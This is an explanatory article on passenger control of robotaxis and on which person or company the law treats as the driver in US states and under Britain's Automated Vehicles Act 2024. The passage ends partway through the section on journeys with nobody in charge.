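# Who controls a car with no driver: passengers' instructions, child riders and the law

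## What a passenger can and cannot control

A robotaxi is a driverless car that carries passengers for hire. Americans can ride in robotaxis from Waymo (owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet), Zoox (owned by Amazon) and Tesla. The rider usually books through a phone app, gets in, buckles up and taps a button to set off. Software then drives the car, with nobody behind the wheel. Zoox has built a vehicle that, according to Amazon, has "no steering wheel or traditional driving controls".

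In a taxi with a human driver, a passenger can name an address, ask for a different corner or tell the driver to hurry. The driver, a licensed adult who can see who is asking, agrees to most requests and refuses the rest on the spot. When software drives, a company or a legislature has to decide in advance which requests the car will carry out, and from whom. The answer depends heavily on what kind of decision the request concerns.

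### Three levels of decision

Researchers who study driving commonly sort its decisions into three levels. Destination decisions settle whether to go, when, and to what address. Manoeuvre decisions settle which lane to use, how fast to drive, whether to overtake and where exactly to stop. Control decisions are the second-by-second steering, braking and accelerating that carry a manoeuvre out. (Engineers call these strategic, tactical and operational.)

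A woman who books a Waymo from her flat in San Francisco to a restaurant across town makes a destination decision. On the way, a delivery van blocks the lane, and the software makes the manoeuvre decision of whether to wait behind it or go around. As the car passes the van, a cyclist wobbles, and the car slows and shifts a few inches to the left. This adjustment is control, and it is over before she could say anything. If she then asks to be dropped off one street further on, she changes the destination, but the software still works out which stretch of kerb the car can use.

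In a robotaxi, the software picks the streets, and the rider affects them only by naming a destination or adding a stop. It therefore makes more sense to group the choice of route with the manoeuvres than with the destination, although engineers often count it as trip planning and people who drive themselves tend to choose their roads when they choose where to go.

### The vocabulary

Most of the standard terms come from J3016, a standard written by SAE International, an engineering body for the vehicle industry. The *dynamic driving task* is everything a driver does in traffic at the manoeuvre and control levels: steering, braking, accelerating and watching the road. It does not include choosing where to go. An *automated driving system*, or ADS, is the hardware and software that together do all of that task while switched on. So the woman on her way to dinner has chosen the destination,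 and the ADS performs the dynamic driving task. In SAE's terms she is a passenger, a person in the vehicle with no role in operating it.

J3016 defines six levels of automation, from 0 to 5, according to how much of the dynamic driving task the system performs and who has to step in when something fails. At level 0 the woman would drive herself across San Francisco, with at most a warning chime or brief emergency braking from the car. At level 1 the system either steers or manages speed. At level 2 it does both, but she has to watch the road the whole way and correct the system's mistakes. At level 3 she may look away while the system drives, but she must take over when it alerts her. At level 4 the system also handles its own failures, within limits that its maker sets, so nobody in the car needs to be ready to drive and she can sit in the back. At level 5 the system does the same without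 those limits.

Only systems at levels 3 to 5 count as an automated driving system (ADS). Waymo's cars run at level 4, which Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) describes as operating without human intervention in predefined areas and conditions. Because the level describes the system in use rather than the car, a *dual-mode vehicle*, which can drive itself but still has a steering wheel and pedals, may make one trip at level 4 and the next at level 0.

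A level 4 system is limited to its *operational design domain*, the places, speeds and conditions for which its maker designed it. In California the company must state this domain when it applies to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) for a permit, and must apply again before it enlarges the area, as staff explain in the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). If the restaurant is outside the domain, the woman cannot get a driverless ride to its door, however she asks.

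When a car cannot or should not continue, it enters a *minimal risk condition*, a low-risk state in which it has usually stopped, though it may not look safe to the person inside. Waymo told riders on a 2024 help page that its system would pull over or, if necessary, stop in the road, and that they should stay belted in and contact support. According to Tesla's *Get Support With Robotaxi*, the car should respond to a collision by stopping in its lane, switching on the hazard lights and calling customer support. A rider who asks to pull over may end up in much the same position, but that request can be refused or delayed, while a car enters a minimal risk condition whether or not anyone inside wants it to.

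### Who may want to instruct the car

The rider may not be the customer. An *account holder* may book a ride for a friend, parent or child and stay at home. On AppleVis, a website for blind users of Apple devices, one person commenting on the Zoox app described this split. A sighted companion had set the destination, and the blind riders did not know where they were going. The commenter asked for a way to see and change the destination in the app. This is one person's experience, but it shows how riders can lack the power to choose their destination when someone else holds the account.

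The most far-reaching instructions come from the company, which writes the software and chooses where the cars operate before any ride begins. Its staff may also get involved during the trip. Andrew Hawkins, transportation editor of the Verge, explained in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026) that remote operators give input when the vehicle's software cannot interpret a situation and sends a request for help. This is *remote assistance*, in which staff elsewhere give advice or permission while the ADS keeps driving, as distinct from *remote driving*, in which a person outside the car steers and brakes.

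Police officers and firefighters also want to direct cars, usually through single manoeuvres such as stopping, going back or using the other lane. In California, emergency officials may now tell a company to clear its cars from an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. San Diego's public transit agency argued to the California Public Utilities Commission that cities and counties should help decide whether driverless services come to them. Commission staff replied that this was a broader policy question that they could not settle while reviewing one company's plan.

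### What riders can do today

The companies' own help pages and statements give a fairly clear picture of the controls on offer.

| | Waymo | Zoox | Tesla Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the destination during the ride | Yes, in the app; riders can also add stops | No such control in the rider manual | No such control on the support page |
| Ask the car to pull over | Yes, in the app or on the in-car screen | Yes, on the touchscreen or through support staff, who confirm the request | Yes, in the app or on the touchscreen |
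| Call support | Yes, in the app or on the in-car screen | Yes, by touchscreen, overhead button, app or phone | Yes, by touchscreen, app or phone |
| Open a door | No door instructions on the in-car features page | Yes, on the touchscreen once the vehicle has parked safely; emergency handle as a last resort | No door instructions on the support page, though riders should get out after a collision if they safely can |
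| Steer, brake, accelerate, or pick a lane or speed | No | No | No |

A control may exist without appearing on a help page, so the gaps for Zoox and Tesla are only weak evidence that those controls are missing, though the AppleVis comment also suggests this for Zoox. Waymo's entry on destinations comes from a company statement in Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves*. The other Waymo entries come from Waymo's *In-car features*, which invites riders to use the screens and the physical seat and window controls but adds that "all other controls are off-limits." This rule matters because most Waymos are Jaguar SUVs with a visible steering wheel, which is there for employees. Waymo said on another 2024 help page that when a car could not continue by itself, a roadside worker would come and drive the rider the rest of the way.

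Of the controls in the table, the pull-over button comes closest to driving, but it only lets the rider request a stop, and the ADS decides where and when. Waymo promises that the car will find a safe spot to stop unless the rider cancels, and Tesla promises the nearest safe location. According to Zoox's *Rider Manual*, support staff first speak to the riders over the vehicle's audio to confirm that they want to stop. The vehicle then pulls over at the earliest safe opportunity, which may not be straight away. Leaving those decisions to the ADS is sensible for most trips, since it has a better view of the traffic than a person in the back. It works much less well for a rider who feels ill or threatened and needs to get out at once.

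Passengers in a Zoox can use the touchscreen to open the kerbside doors only when the vehicle has parked somewhere safe to get out. After a requested stop, support staff help open them. Zoox reserves the two mechanical handles, in diagonally opposite window wells, for when staff tell riders to leave immediately or when riders cannot reach staff in an emergency.

Passengers also have to follow instructions. A Zoox will not set off until everyone has buckled up, and the company may end the ride if a rider unbuckles and ignores the reminder. Zoox staff can watch and listen to the cabin as needed, and the company asks riders to follow their directions at all times. On this reading, a rider is more like an aeroplane passenger than a customer giving orders.

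Where a control is located also affects who can use it. According to Waymo's statement, destination changes are made in the app, so they are up to whoever holds the phone and the account. The pull-over option is also on the in-car screen, so a guest without the app can still stop the car. Android Authority's *Waymo's self-driving cars get Gemini integration* (2026) reported in August that in Waymo's newest vehicle, the Ojai, the controls move between three screens depending on which seats are occupied, and riders can also ask Gemini, Google's AI assistant, to pull over. Both features make it easier for everyone in the car to stop it, but they give the system little information about whether the person asking is eight years old, drunk or confused.

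In California, the DMV decides whether driverless cars may use the roads, and the Public Utilities Commission regulates the carrying of paying passengers. A company that charges for driverless rides must give the Commission a passenger safety plan, and Commission staff approved Waymo's updated plan on August 14, 2026. The plan describes several newer features. Riders can adjust pickup and drop-off points in real time, sound the horn to find their car, and use an on-screen prompt to signal that they need urgent help. Support agents can arrange a replacement Waymo if a trip is cut short. The plan also keeps the rule that account holders in California must be at least 18.

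Waymo riders can briefly sound the horn when the car is at the pickup point, according to Waymo's *Accessibility features*. J3016 lists sounding the horn among the subtasks of driving, so this may be the only part of the dynamic driving task that a Waymo rider can perform. *Accessibility features* also describes a setting to minimise walking time, which gives riders a little influence over where the car pulls up, though as a standing preference rather than an order.

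Before the plan was approved, staff checked that it was complete against the Commission's requirements, but their letter reports no test of how the features perform on the road. Those requirements guarantee riders little control. The company must let passengers contact it during the ride and make sure they get a timely and complete answer. The letter's list of what a plan must contain doesn't include a button that stops the car or a right to change the destination.

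### How many cars, and where

Waymo dominates the business. In May 2026, the company said it provided 500,000 trips a week and aimed to reach a million during the year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026). A recall in November covered its entire driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. An earlier recall in June, which the federal car-safety regulator NHTSA (2026) acknowledged in a letter, covered 3,871 vehicles, all with Waymo's fifth-generation system. CNN counted 13 service areas, according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), while Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* gives 15 metropolitan areas.

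Zoox is much smaller than Waymo. The Next Web (2026) reported that in June Zoox had roughly 50 vehicles and gave free rides in Austin, San Francisco, Las Vegas and Miami while it waited for federal permission to charge fares. The Los Angeles Times noted in May that Tesla did not match Waymo's scale either.

Waymo began carrying riders on California freeways in November 2025, paused in May 2026 because of construction zones and flooded roads, and resumed in July. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) covers part of this history. On November 5 three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on a Bay Area freeway, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. Waymo abruptly narrowed its operational design domain (the conditions in which its cars are designed to drive themselves) to keep them away from freeway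 closures. Three days later three more drove through coned-off roadworks, according to Infobae.

On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo went further than the order required. It told the Associated Press that it had "temporarily restricted commercial freeway rides" in all the markets where it offered them (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Those markets were the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. On November 19 Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA, one over closed freeway lanes and one over officers directing traffic by hand at intersections. It had finished the software update for hand signals but was still working on the one for closed lanes (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway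 lanes, manual traffic control*).

A Waymo passenger in San Francisco can still ride to the airport on surface streets. "It's not a lot of fun," said Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, according to WFTV. The passenger cannot choose the freeway instead, even if she would accept the risk. Waymo cannot take passengers on freeways in California until it satisfies the DMV that it has fixed the fault. In Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California's order does not apply, Waymo itself decided to keep passengers off the freeway.

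## The software as driver in American law

California's DMV addressed its freeway order to Waymo, and no one riding in the cars had to answer for how they drove. Most American vehicle law, however, assumes that a person sits behind a steering wheel and is responsible for the driving. Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, encountered this assumption in 2015 while designing a car with no steering wheel or pedals.

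### Google's question to the federal regulator

In the United States, a carmaker certifies for itself that each new design meets the federal safety standards. Many of those standards refer to the driver. For example, a belted driver must be able to reach certain controls, and the mirrors must give the driver a particular view. Federal rules defined the driver as "the occupant of a motor vehicle seated immediately behind the steering control system," a description that nobody in Google's car could fit.

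Google wrote to NHTSA on November 12, 2015, suggesting ways to interpret the word "driver" for a car with no human driver. The agency could decide that the word had no meaning for such a car, so that rules using it did not apply. It could read "driver" as the self-driving system (an ADS, in today's terms). For some rules, it could treat whoever sat in the left front seat as the driver, even though that person could not drive the car.

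NHTSA (2016) replied on February 4 that it would interpret "driver" to mean the self-driving system. In its view, the definition was essentially about who controls the steering, and no occupant of Google's car could steer, even one who found the steering mechanism and sat right behind it. The agency therefore thought it more reasonable to look for "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving", and it declined to treat the person in the left front seat as the driver.

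The answer was of limited help to Google, because an agency can use an interpretation to clarify a rule but not to contradict its plain words. The ADS counted as the driver under the brake standard, but the standard required a foot control, and NHTSA observed that the system "will have neither feet nor hands". The car therefore still failed the standard. Google had the same problem with rules requiring that a person be able to cancel the turn signal by hand and that the driver be able to switch headlamp beams with a hand or foot.

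The wording of other rules was no obstacle, but NHTSA had no way to check whether the car complied with them. It agreed that a rear-view image could go to the software instead of a human driver. But it had no test for whether the software would get as much information about what was behind the car as a human driver would, and it would not accept that the car complied without one. It suggested that Google apply for exemptions in the meantime, since new rules can take a long time to write.

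In the letter, NHTSA left the definition of "driver" unchanged and gave it a special reading only for the design that Google had described. The agency kept the right to change its mind and said that it would consider updating the definition.

### Google's case against passenger controls

Google argued that it was safer to leave out the wheel and pedals, because passengers who could steer, brake or work the turn signals might try to override the system's decisions. As NHTSA described it, this argument rested on Google's belief that the system would consistently make the best decisions for the people in the car and for everyone else on the road, in which case every override would be a mistake.

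Google could have relied on a weaker premise, that passengers drive worse than the software on average. A passenger who looks up from her phone and grabs the steering wheel probably does. But an average does not settle what should happen when the passenger can plainly see that the car is wrong, as when Waymo's cars drove into closed roadworks in November 2026. A passenger with a brake pedal might well have done better than the software in one of those cars.

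NHTSA wrote that it understood why cancelling a turn signal by hand could interfere with a decision the system had already made, but that it could not resolve the matter through an interpretation. It did agree that passengers might benefit from seeing some of the car's warning lights, which would inform them without giving them control. It also suggested that a future rule might need to address how to protect people inside a car whose software controls when it starts moving.

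The pull-over button on today's robotaxis is a compromise on this point, because it lets riders interrupt the trip without giving them a brake pedal.

### Who ran the red light?

NHTSA's letter concerned the equipment a car must have. As IndustryWeek's *Google Car Could Be Its Own Driver* noted at the time, the letter did not change the rules of the road. States license drivers, write most traffic rules and enforce them, so who counts as the driver when a car breaks one of those rules is mainly a matter of state law.

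Suppose a passenger in the back seat of a robotaxi taps "start ride", and the car then runs a red light in front of a police officer. The answers below to the question of who is legally the driver come from three states and from a model law that states can adopt.

| | Driver or operator | Who answers for the red light |
|---|---|---|
| Alabama | The ADS, if three conditions hold | The section defining the operator names nobody |
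| Texas | The ADS | The vehicle's owner, or the company that holds the state's authorization |
| California | The person in the driver's seat or, if it is empty, whoever causes the technology to engage | The manufacturer, through a notice that the DMV reviews |
| Uniform Act (model law) | The company that has registered as the "automated-driving provider" | The same company |

Alabama's rule took effect in October 2024. Under the Alabama Code's *When automated driving system deemed to be operator of an ADS-equipped vehicle* (2024), the ADS counts as the operator when it is switched on and solely responsible for driving, it is operated and maintained as the manufacturer intended, and the car has not asked a human to take over. An ordinary robotaxi ride meets all three conditions, so if the car runs a red light, the law treats the software as the operator, not the passenger.

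The maintenance condition could still leave it unclear who the operator is. If the company had put off a sensor repair that the manufacturer required, the ADS would no longer automatically be the operator, and the section does not name another. A court would then have to rely on the ordinary meaning of "operator". The passenger who tapped the button could qualify, but the argument would be weak because she had no way of knowing about the sensor.

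The condition about taking over matters more for a level 3 car, whose human user must respond to an alert. Once the alert sounds, Alabama law no longer automatically treats the software as the operator, even if the software keeps steering for several seconds before the human responds.

Under the Texas Transportation Code's *Operator of Automated Motor Vehicle* (2017), the owner of the automated driving system (ADS) counted as the operator for the purposes of traffic law, even if that owner was far from the car. In 2025, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* made the ADS itself the operator. Police must now issue any ticket to the vehicle's owner or, if the car is running under a state authorization, to the company that holds the authorization. Companies need this authorization to carry passengers or goods commercially without a human driver. The law took effect on September 1, 2025, and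 the authorization requirement became enforceable on May 28, 2026, according to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* page.

In Texas, if a robotaxi's software runs a red light, the robotaxi company gets the ticket. People who own a self-driving car are worse off than people who hire one. The authorization requirement does not apply to personal use, so the owner would get the ticket, even if she was asleep in the back and the fault was in software she could not have changed.

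Texas police have also received a different account of the law. TxDMV's *Senate Bill 2807 (89R) Law Enforcement Information Sheet* (2026) describes the operator as the entity or person who causes the ADS to engage. An officer who relied on that sentence alone might conclude that the passenger became the operator when she tapped the button. The sheet adds that the operator is generally the party responsible for meeting the authorization requirements, so the department probably had companies in mind. The sheet cannot override a statute, but an officer at the roadside is more likely to have read the sheet than the statute.

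California's statute does contain the test that the Texas handout describes. Under Section 38750 of the California Vehicle Code, the operator of an autonomous vehicle is the person in the driver's seat or, if nobody is sitting there, the person who "causes the autonomous technology to engage." This could make the passenger in the back the operator, because her tap is the last human action before the car moves off.

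The fourth answer comes from the Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act* (2019). The Commission's lawyers draft model laws for the states, which have no legal force until a state enacts them. Under this act, a company volunteers to be the legal driver. It declares to the state, under penalty of perjury, that it can do the job and that enough evidence shows its system can obey the rules of the road. It then lists the vehicles for which it accepts responsibility. If no company has listed a vehicle, the owner cannot register it or use it on public roads.

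The company is then the "exclusive driver" whenever the software is driving, so it alone is responsible if the car runs a red light. The drafters did not expect perfect software, so they require a company to take reasonable steps to comply with traffic law. A company does not break the law merely by building a car that can cross a double yellow line to avoid a crash. But when one of its cars commits a violation, the company is responsible, however careful it was.

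This is better for private owners than Texas law. If an automaker sells self-driving cars to the public and registers as their provider, it gets the ticket instead of the owner. The drafters thought such cars would be "driven not by individuals or even computers but by companies", because someone with technical skill has to keep supplying updates and support long after the sale.

### Could the passenger be driving?

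Naming a destination is not driving in Texas or California. Both states exclude the choice of destinations and waypoints from their definitions of the dynamic driving task, so a rider can also add a stop without becoming a driver. Under that wording, even a rider who used a string of waypoints to force the car down a particular street would only be planning a trip. In a 2013 policy statement that it later quoted in its letter to Google, NHTSA had used the word "driver" more loosely, for the person who gives a fully self-driving car its destination.

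Pressing the start button is a harder case, because turning on a conventional car can be part of driving it. The Uniform Act's drafters wrote that people do not need a driving licence for a "completely automated trip" even if they sit in the driver's seat and turn on the vehicle, acts the drafters acknowledged might count as driving in an ordinary car. The exemption applies only if the software can handle the whole journey and reach a minimal risk condition by itself. A car that drives itself only on freeways still needs a licensed driver, because pulling onto the shoulder when the freeway ends does not complete the trip.

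Passengers have less protection in states without a special rule. The drafters warned that the ordinary definitions of "driver" and "operator" tend to be broad, and that police might be able to act against an occupant, the owner or the manufacturer. This breadth matters in practice because drunk-driving law often applies to people who have not yet moved the car.

California's regulators have tried to keep passengers out of the operator's role. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which contains the rules approved in April 2026, defines a passenger as someone who may call the car and tell it where to go but does not "engage the technology", monitor the car or drive it. The DMV kept this wording from its earlier rules, which appear in the California Code of Regulations' *Definitions*.

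The definition can be read in two ways. It may mean that nothing a passenger ordinarily does counts as engaging the technology. Or it may mean that anyone who engages the technology is not a passenger, in which case it does not help decide whether a rider's tap on the button counts as engaging it.

A robotaxi passenger can argue that she did not cause the ADS to engage, because the car was already using it when it drove to the pickup point. Her tap starts the next leg of the car's journey. It is much more plausible that the company, which put the car on the road that morning, caused the ADS to engage. This argument does not work for a woman who gets into her own car and switches on its ADS before leaving home. The statute's words fit her quite well, and if she is in the driver's seat, she is the operator regardless of who pressed the button.

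Treating the passenger in the back as the operator could also be unfair. She did not see the light change and had no brake pedal, yet the law would make her responsible for a decision that the company had deliberately kept her from making.

Asking a car to pull over is closer to driving than choosing a destination, because it concerns a manoeuvre. Texas defines a "human driver" as a person in the vehicle who controls all or part of the dynamic driving task. A rider who asks to pull over probably does not meet that definition, because the software chooses the place and carries out the stop. A button that made the car change lanes at once would be a harder case. Texas lists deciding when to change lanes as part of the driving task, so a passenger who pressed the button might count as a human driver. Companies therefore have a legal reason, in addition to Google's safety argument, to let riders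 make requests but leave the final decision to the ADS.

Waymo's horn button raises a similar question, because California's rules follow J3016 in counting the horn as part of driving. But a rider who honks to find her car does not become its driver, because the DMV uses "driver" only for a person who drives or physically controls the car when the ADS is not driving.

If a passenger in a dual-mode car grabs the wheel because the car is about to hit a lorry, the plain words of California's rules would make her the driver once she was in physical control and the ADS had stopped driving. The Uniform Act's drafters suggested more protection for the passenger. If a person reasonably ends automated driving to escape an imminent danger that the ADS caused, a court may treat the automated driving as continuing until the danger has passed or got worse. The company would then remain the legal driver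 while the passenger tried to avoid the crash. The suggestion appears only in the drafters' comments, and they left difficult cases to the courts, but it would mean that passengers didn't have to risk a lawsuit to prevent a crash.

### The San Bruno stop

Late on a Friday night in September 2025, police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, were looking for drunk drivers when a Waymo made an illegal U-turn in front of them. They pulled it over and found no driver and, according to ABC7 News' *Waymo pulled over by San Bruno police for making illegal U-turn* (2025), no passenger. The officers let the car go without a ticket, and the department explained online that its "citation books don't have a box for 'robot'." They told Waymo about the "glitch" and hoped the company would reprogram the car.

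Many commenters on the department's post were angry that police had not ticketed the company. According to Newsday (2025), Sergeant Scott Smithmatungol said that officers could leave a parking ticket with the vehicle but could ticket only a human driver or operator for a moving violation. California law already defined a kind of operator who need not be in the car, so it might seem that police could have used that definition.

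A ticket for a moving violation had to go to a licensed person and counted against that person's driving licence, according to Jonathan Groveman, a DMV spokesman quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026). To issue one for the U-turn, the officers would have had to find an individual who had caused the technology to engage, possibly from an office, and put the violation on that person's record. A passenger would have been easier to find, but fortunately the law did not encourage the officers to look for one.

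Since July 1, 2026, California police have been able to send the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" for an alleged breach of state traffic law or a local traffic ordinance while the ADS was driving. "Manufacturer" includes a company that installs self-driving technology in another company's vehicle, so a notice about one of Waymo's Jaguars goes to Waymo. The manufacturer must respond within 72 hours, according to *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington.

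The DMV then reviews the incident and decides what the company has to fix. If the company cannot correct the problem or its cars keep breaking the rules, the DMV can restrict or suspend its permit. It can also limit how many cars the company operates, and where, how fast and in what weather they drive, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Groveman said the notices go to manufacturers because manufacturers are responsible for "correcting the behavior".

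The notice works better than the statute's definition of an operator for the passenger whose car ran the red light, because the officer can send it to the manufacturer without working out who engaged the technology.

### Is there anyone to punish?

Software cannot pay a fine, lose its licence or go to prison. If the law calls it the driver, there may be nobody to punish when it drives badly. This objection applies most strongly to Alabama's definition, which identifies the software as the operator and adds nothing further. Some duties also make no sense for a machine. Texas requires the vehicle, a person acting on its behalf or any human driver to follow the state's rules after a collision, and in practice the company will have to do this for a driverless car.

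Part of the objection is easy to answer. Legislators can say that the software drove and still send the ticket to a person or company that can pay it, as Texas does, or they can make the company the driver from the start, as the Uniform Act would. Gregory Keating, a law professor at the University of Southern California, took a similar view in Popular Science's *What happens when driverless cars break the law?*. Since someone owns and operates these cars, he said, the law should treat them like any other licensed driver. But he admitted that "in practice, I don't know what's going on."

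It is less clear that a ticket will change what a large company does. Parking tickets offer some evidence, because they go to a vehicle's registered owner, which for a robotaxi is usually the company. Waymo received 589 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2024, with $65,065 in fines, according to Popular Science, citing the Washington Post. *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026) reports that the company received 8,309 more between January 2025 and July 17, 2026, and paid $957,008, or about $115 a ticket. Waymo received almost as many in the first half of 2026 as in all of 2025. Its fleet was also growing, so the figures do not show that each car was parking worse, but the fines had not stopped the illegal parking.

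According to Speedway Media's *Who Gets a Ticket When a Driverless Car Is Pulled Over?* (2026), the self-driving safety specialist Philip Koopman said that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a large technology company, but that a documented record of violations gives the DMV leverage to act on patterns. In CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*, Ahmed Banafa, an engineering professor at San Jose State University, called the notices "the only way they can force a company to do better". Dave Cortese, a state senator who wants stricter rules, said in the same report that the notices might not change much in the short term.

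Koopman's view fits the DMV's freeway order of November 2026 best. The DMV based that order on an "imminent hazard", which under its rules means that severe injury is substantially likely if the cars keep operating until investigators finish. There is no evidence that police notices led to the order. But the order shows that a regulator can penalize a company in a way no court could penalize a single driver, by taking thousands of cars off the freeway at once.

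Suspending a robotaxi permit also takes the service away from everyone who relies on it, while suspending a reckless driver's licence affects mainly that driver. Regulators may therefore hesitate to suspend a permit over anything short of serious danger. Texas law requires such restraint. The state's motor vehicle department can restrict a company for unsafe operation only when a car has caused, or is likely to cause, serious bodily injury, and it must first give the company time to fix the problem. The owner of a robotaxi that ran a series of red lights on empty streets might receive only tickets.

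Another reply to the objection is that traffic penalties exist mainly to make people drive better, and software can improve without being punished. A single update can stop a whole fleet from making illegal U-turns, whereas a ticket may correct only one driver. The San Bruno officers expected this kind of fix when they called Waymo. The argument holds as long as the update works. In November, Waymo's first attempt to keep its cars out of freeway roadworks failed within days.

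People injured by a driverless car can also sue. Lem Garcia argued in October that the notices may quickly affect how companies respond to crashes and what evidence they must hand over in lawsuits (*Calif. AV Notices Reshape Crash Data Preservation, Discovery*, 2026). The Uniform Act likewise leaves other legal remedies in place. For a company of Waymo's size, a large damages award is likely to matter more than a ticket. California will also fine companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, 2026).

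The objection is strongest when someone dies. A human driver who recklessly kills a pedestrian can go to prison, but a company cannot. Texas made it a crime to run a commercial driverless service without authorization, and each day counts as a separate offence, but that punishes a company for operating without permission rather than for driving badly. None of the four definitions makes an engineer or manager personally responsible when a car runs a red light and kills someone. Prosecutors might still be able to charge one under general criminal law if they could show that he knew of the fault and ignored it. The passenger who tapped "start ride" would be much easier to identify, but she is the wrong person to punish because she could not have stopped the car in time.

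## Britain's user-in-charge

Under California's statute, a woman who sits in the driver's seat of her own car while the software drives is the operator. In Britain, the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* would give her a separate legal role, the *user-in-charge*, meaning a person who could take control of the car but is not driving it. She would keep most of a driver's legal duties, but no court could convict her for how the software drove.

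The Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission, public bodies that recommend changes to the law, devised the role and recommended it in a joint report on automated vehicles in January 2022. They also recommended a second arrangement, in which a licensed company oversees journeys that need nobody in the car who can drive. Parliament adopted both, but most of the Act had not taken effect by late 2026.

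### Who is in charge?

Suppose a mother takes her ten-year-old son to school in a family car that can drive itself on main roads. She sits behind the wheel, he sits in the back, and she switches on the self-driving feature. She is the user-in-charge if she meets the three conditions in section 46. The government must have authorised the car and this feature for use with a user-in-charge, the feature must be engaged, and she must be in the car and in a position to control it, but not controlling it. "Control" means control of the vehicle's motion, so she can choose the destination and still be the user-in-charge.

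Under Part 1 of the Act, the government can authorise a feature only if the car can use it to travel autonomously, safely and legally. A car is not travelling autonomously if someone is watching it or the road so that they can step in at once. A person using a level 2 system has to watch the road, so they remain an ordinary driver.

Every authorised vehicle must also have an *authorised self-driving entity*, a company with general responsibility for keeping the car up to the required standard. According to the law firm CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, this company will usually be the manufacturer or developer. If the car runs a red light, the government can suspend or withdraw its authorisation without the company's agreement.

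### What the mother still answers for

The mother commits no offence if the software runs that red light. Section 47 protects her from any offence "arising from the way in which a vehicle is driven", which includes the use of signals and lights. The Act treats penalty charges the same way. The protection can continue after the automated driving ends. If the software steers onto the wrong side of the road and she grabs the wheel, she is not guilty of an offence that results from the software's mistake, unless her own driving then falls below the standard of a careful and competent driver. The drafters of America's Uniform Act suggested something similar.

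For other purposes, section 49 treats her as the driver. Her immunity does not cover "the condition or qualifications of the driver", so she must hold a licence and be fit to drive. The Law Commissions also expected a user-in-charge to keep duties such as insuring the car and making sure children wear seat belts. British law makes the driver responsible for belting in passengers under 14, and a ten-year-old shorter than 135 centimetres normally needs a booster seat too. If police find the boy unbelted, his mother is liable even though software was driving. This seems fair, because the software cannot fasten his belt and she can check it without watching the road.

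She also has to pay tolls, and she is responsible if she gets out and leaves the car parked illegally. She loses her immunity if she tampers with the car's equipment to make the system work in places where it isn't authorised. If she switches the system on when the car is obviously dangerous, for example because a tyre is badly damaged, she faces up to two years in prison, or up to life if the car's condition causes a death.

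Under the Act, a user-in-charge may look away from the road, but she has to stay in her seat. Suppose her son is sick on the way to school and she climbs into the back to help him while the car keeps driving. Section 49 still treats her as the driver until someone else takes charge or the system disengages. But she is no longer in a position to control the car, so on a literal reading she loses the immunity in section 47. She probably also commits a separate offence, because nobody is left who could take the wheel.

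### When she has to take over

As the car nears the end of the roads where it can drive itself, it issues a *transition demand*, a signal that the user-in-charge must take control within a set period. The government has to write requirements for this signal. Anyone who may legally be a user-in-charge must be able to perceive it, including people with disabilities, so a chime alone would not be enough for a deaf driver. The Act does not set the period in seconds, but it must be long enough for the user-in-charge to prepare and take control, and the car must keep driving safely until it ends. The car must then signal again, and deal safely with the situation if the user-in-charge has not responded.

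Once the period ends, the mother loses her immunity, even if she has not touched the wheel. If she was asleep and the car stopped where it blocked traffic, a court could judge her as it would a driver who had done the same. But she is still immune for an offence caused by the car failing to deal safely with her lack of response, for example by swerving into the next lane.

The Act puts much of the burden of proof on her. To claim immunity, she must prove that she was the user-in-charge and that the period had not run out. She will probably need the car's records to do this. If she claims instead that the car responded unsafely after the deadline, she only has to produce enough evidence to raise the issue. The prosecution must then disprove her claim beyond reasonable doubt.

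### Can an inattentive person take over safely?

Critics of the role object that the law lets the mother stop paying attention and then expects her to drive at short notice. If she is testing her son on his spellings when the signal comes, she has to look up, work out where the other cars are and take the wheel. Someone who had been watching the road would already know where most of those cars were.

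The Law Commissions agreed that people are bad at monitoring a machine that rarely needs them, and concluded that the law should not rely on them to do so. Under their scheme, the user-in-charge has to respond only to a clear signal that gives her enough time. She does not have to notice hazards herself, and the software must handle anything more sudden. If she fails to respond, the car must at least stop to reduce the danger.

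This is a good answer to the worry that she will miss a cyclist while reading, because spotting the cyclist is the software's job. It is less convincing for the first moments after she takes over, when she may misjudge the gap to the next car even if she took the wheel before the deadline. Stopping is not always safe either, especially on a fast road. The Act requires the government to secure a long enough period and a safe response only so far as it considers this "reasonably practicable". The role's safety will therefore depend largely on the requirements ministers set for each kind of car.

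### Journeys with nobody in charge

The second arrangement covers cars with an authorised "no-user-in-charge" feature. Such a car can travel with only passengers or freight, or empty. The self-driving entity is still responsible for how the car drives, but a licensed company, the *no-user-in-charge operator*, must also oversee the journey. The Act gives the operator general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. The operator must be of good repute, financially sound and competent.

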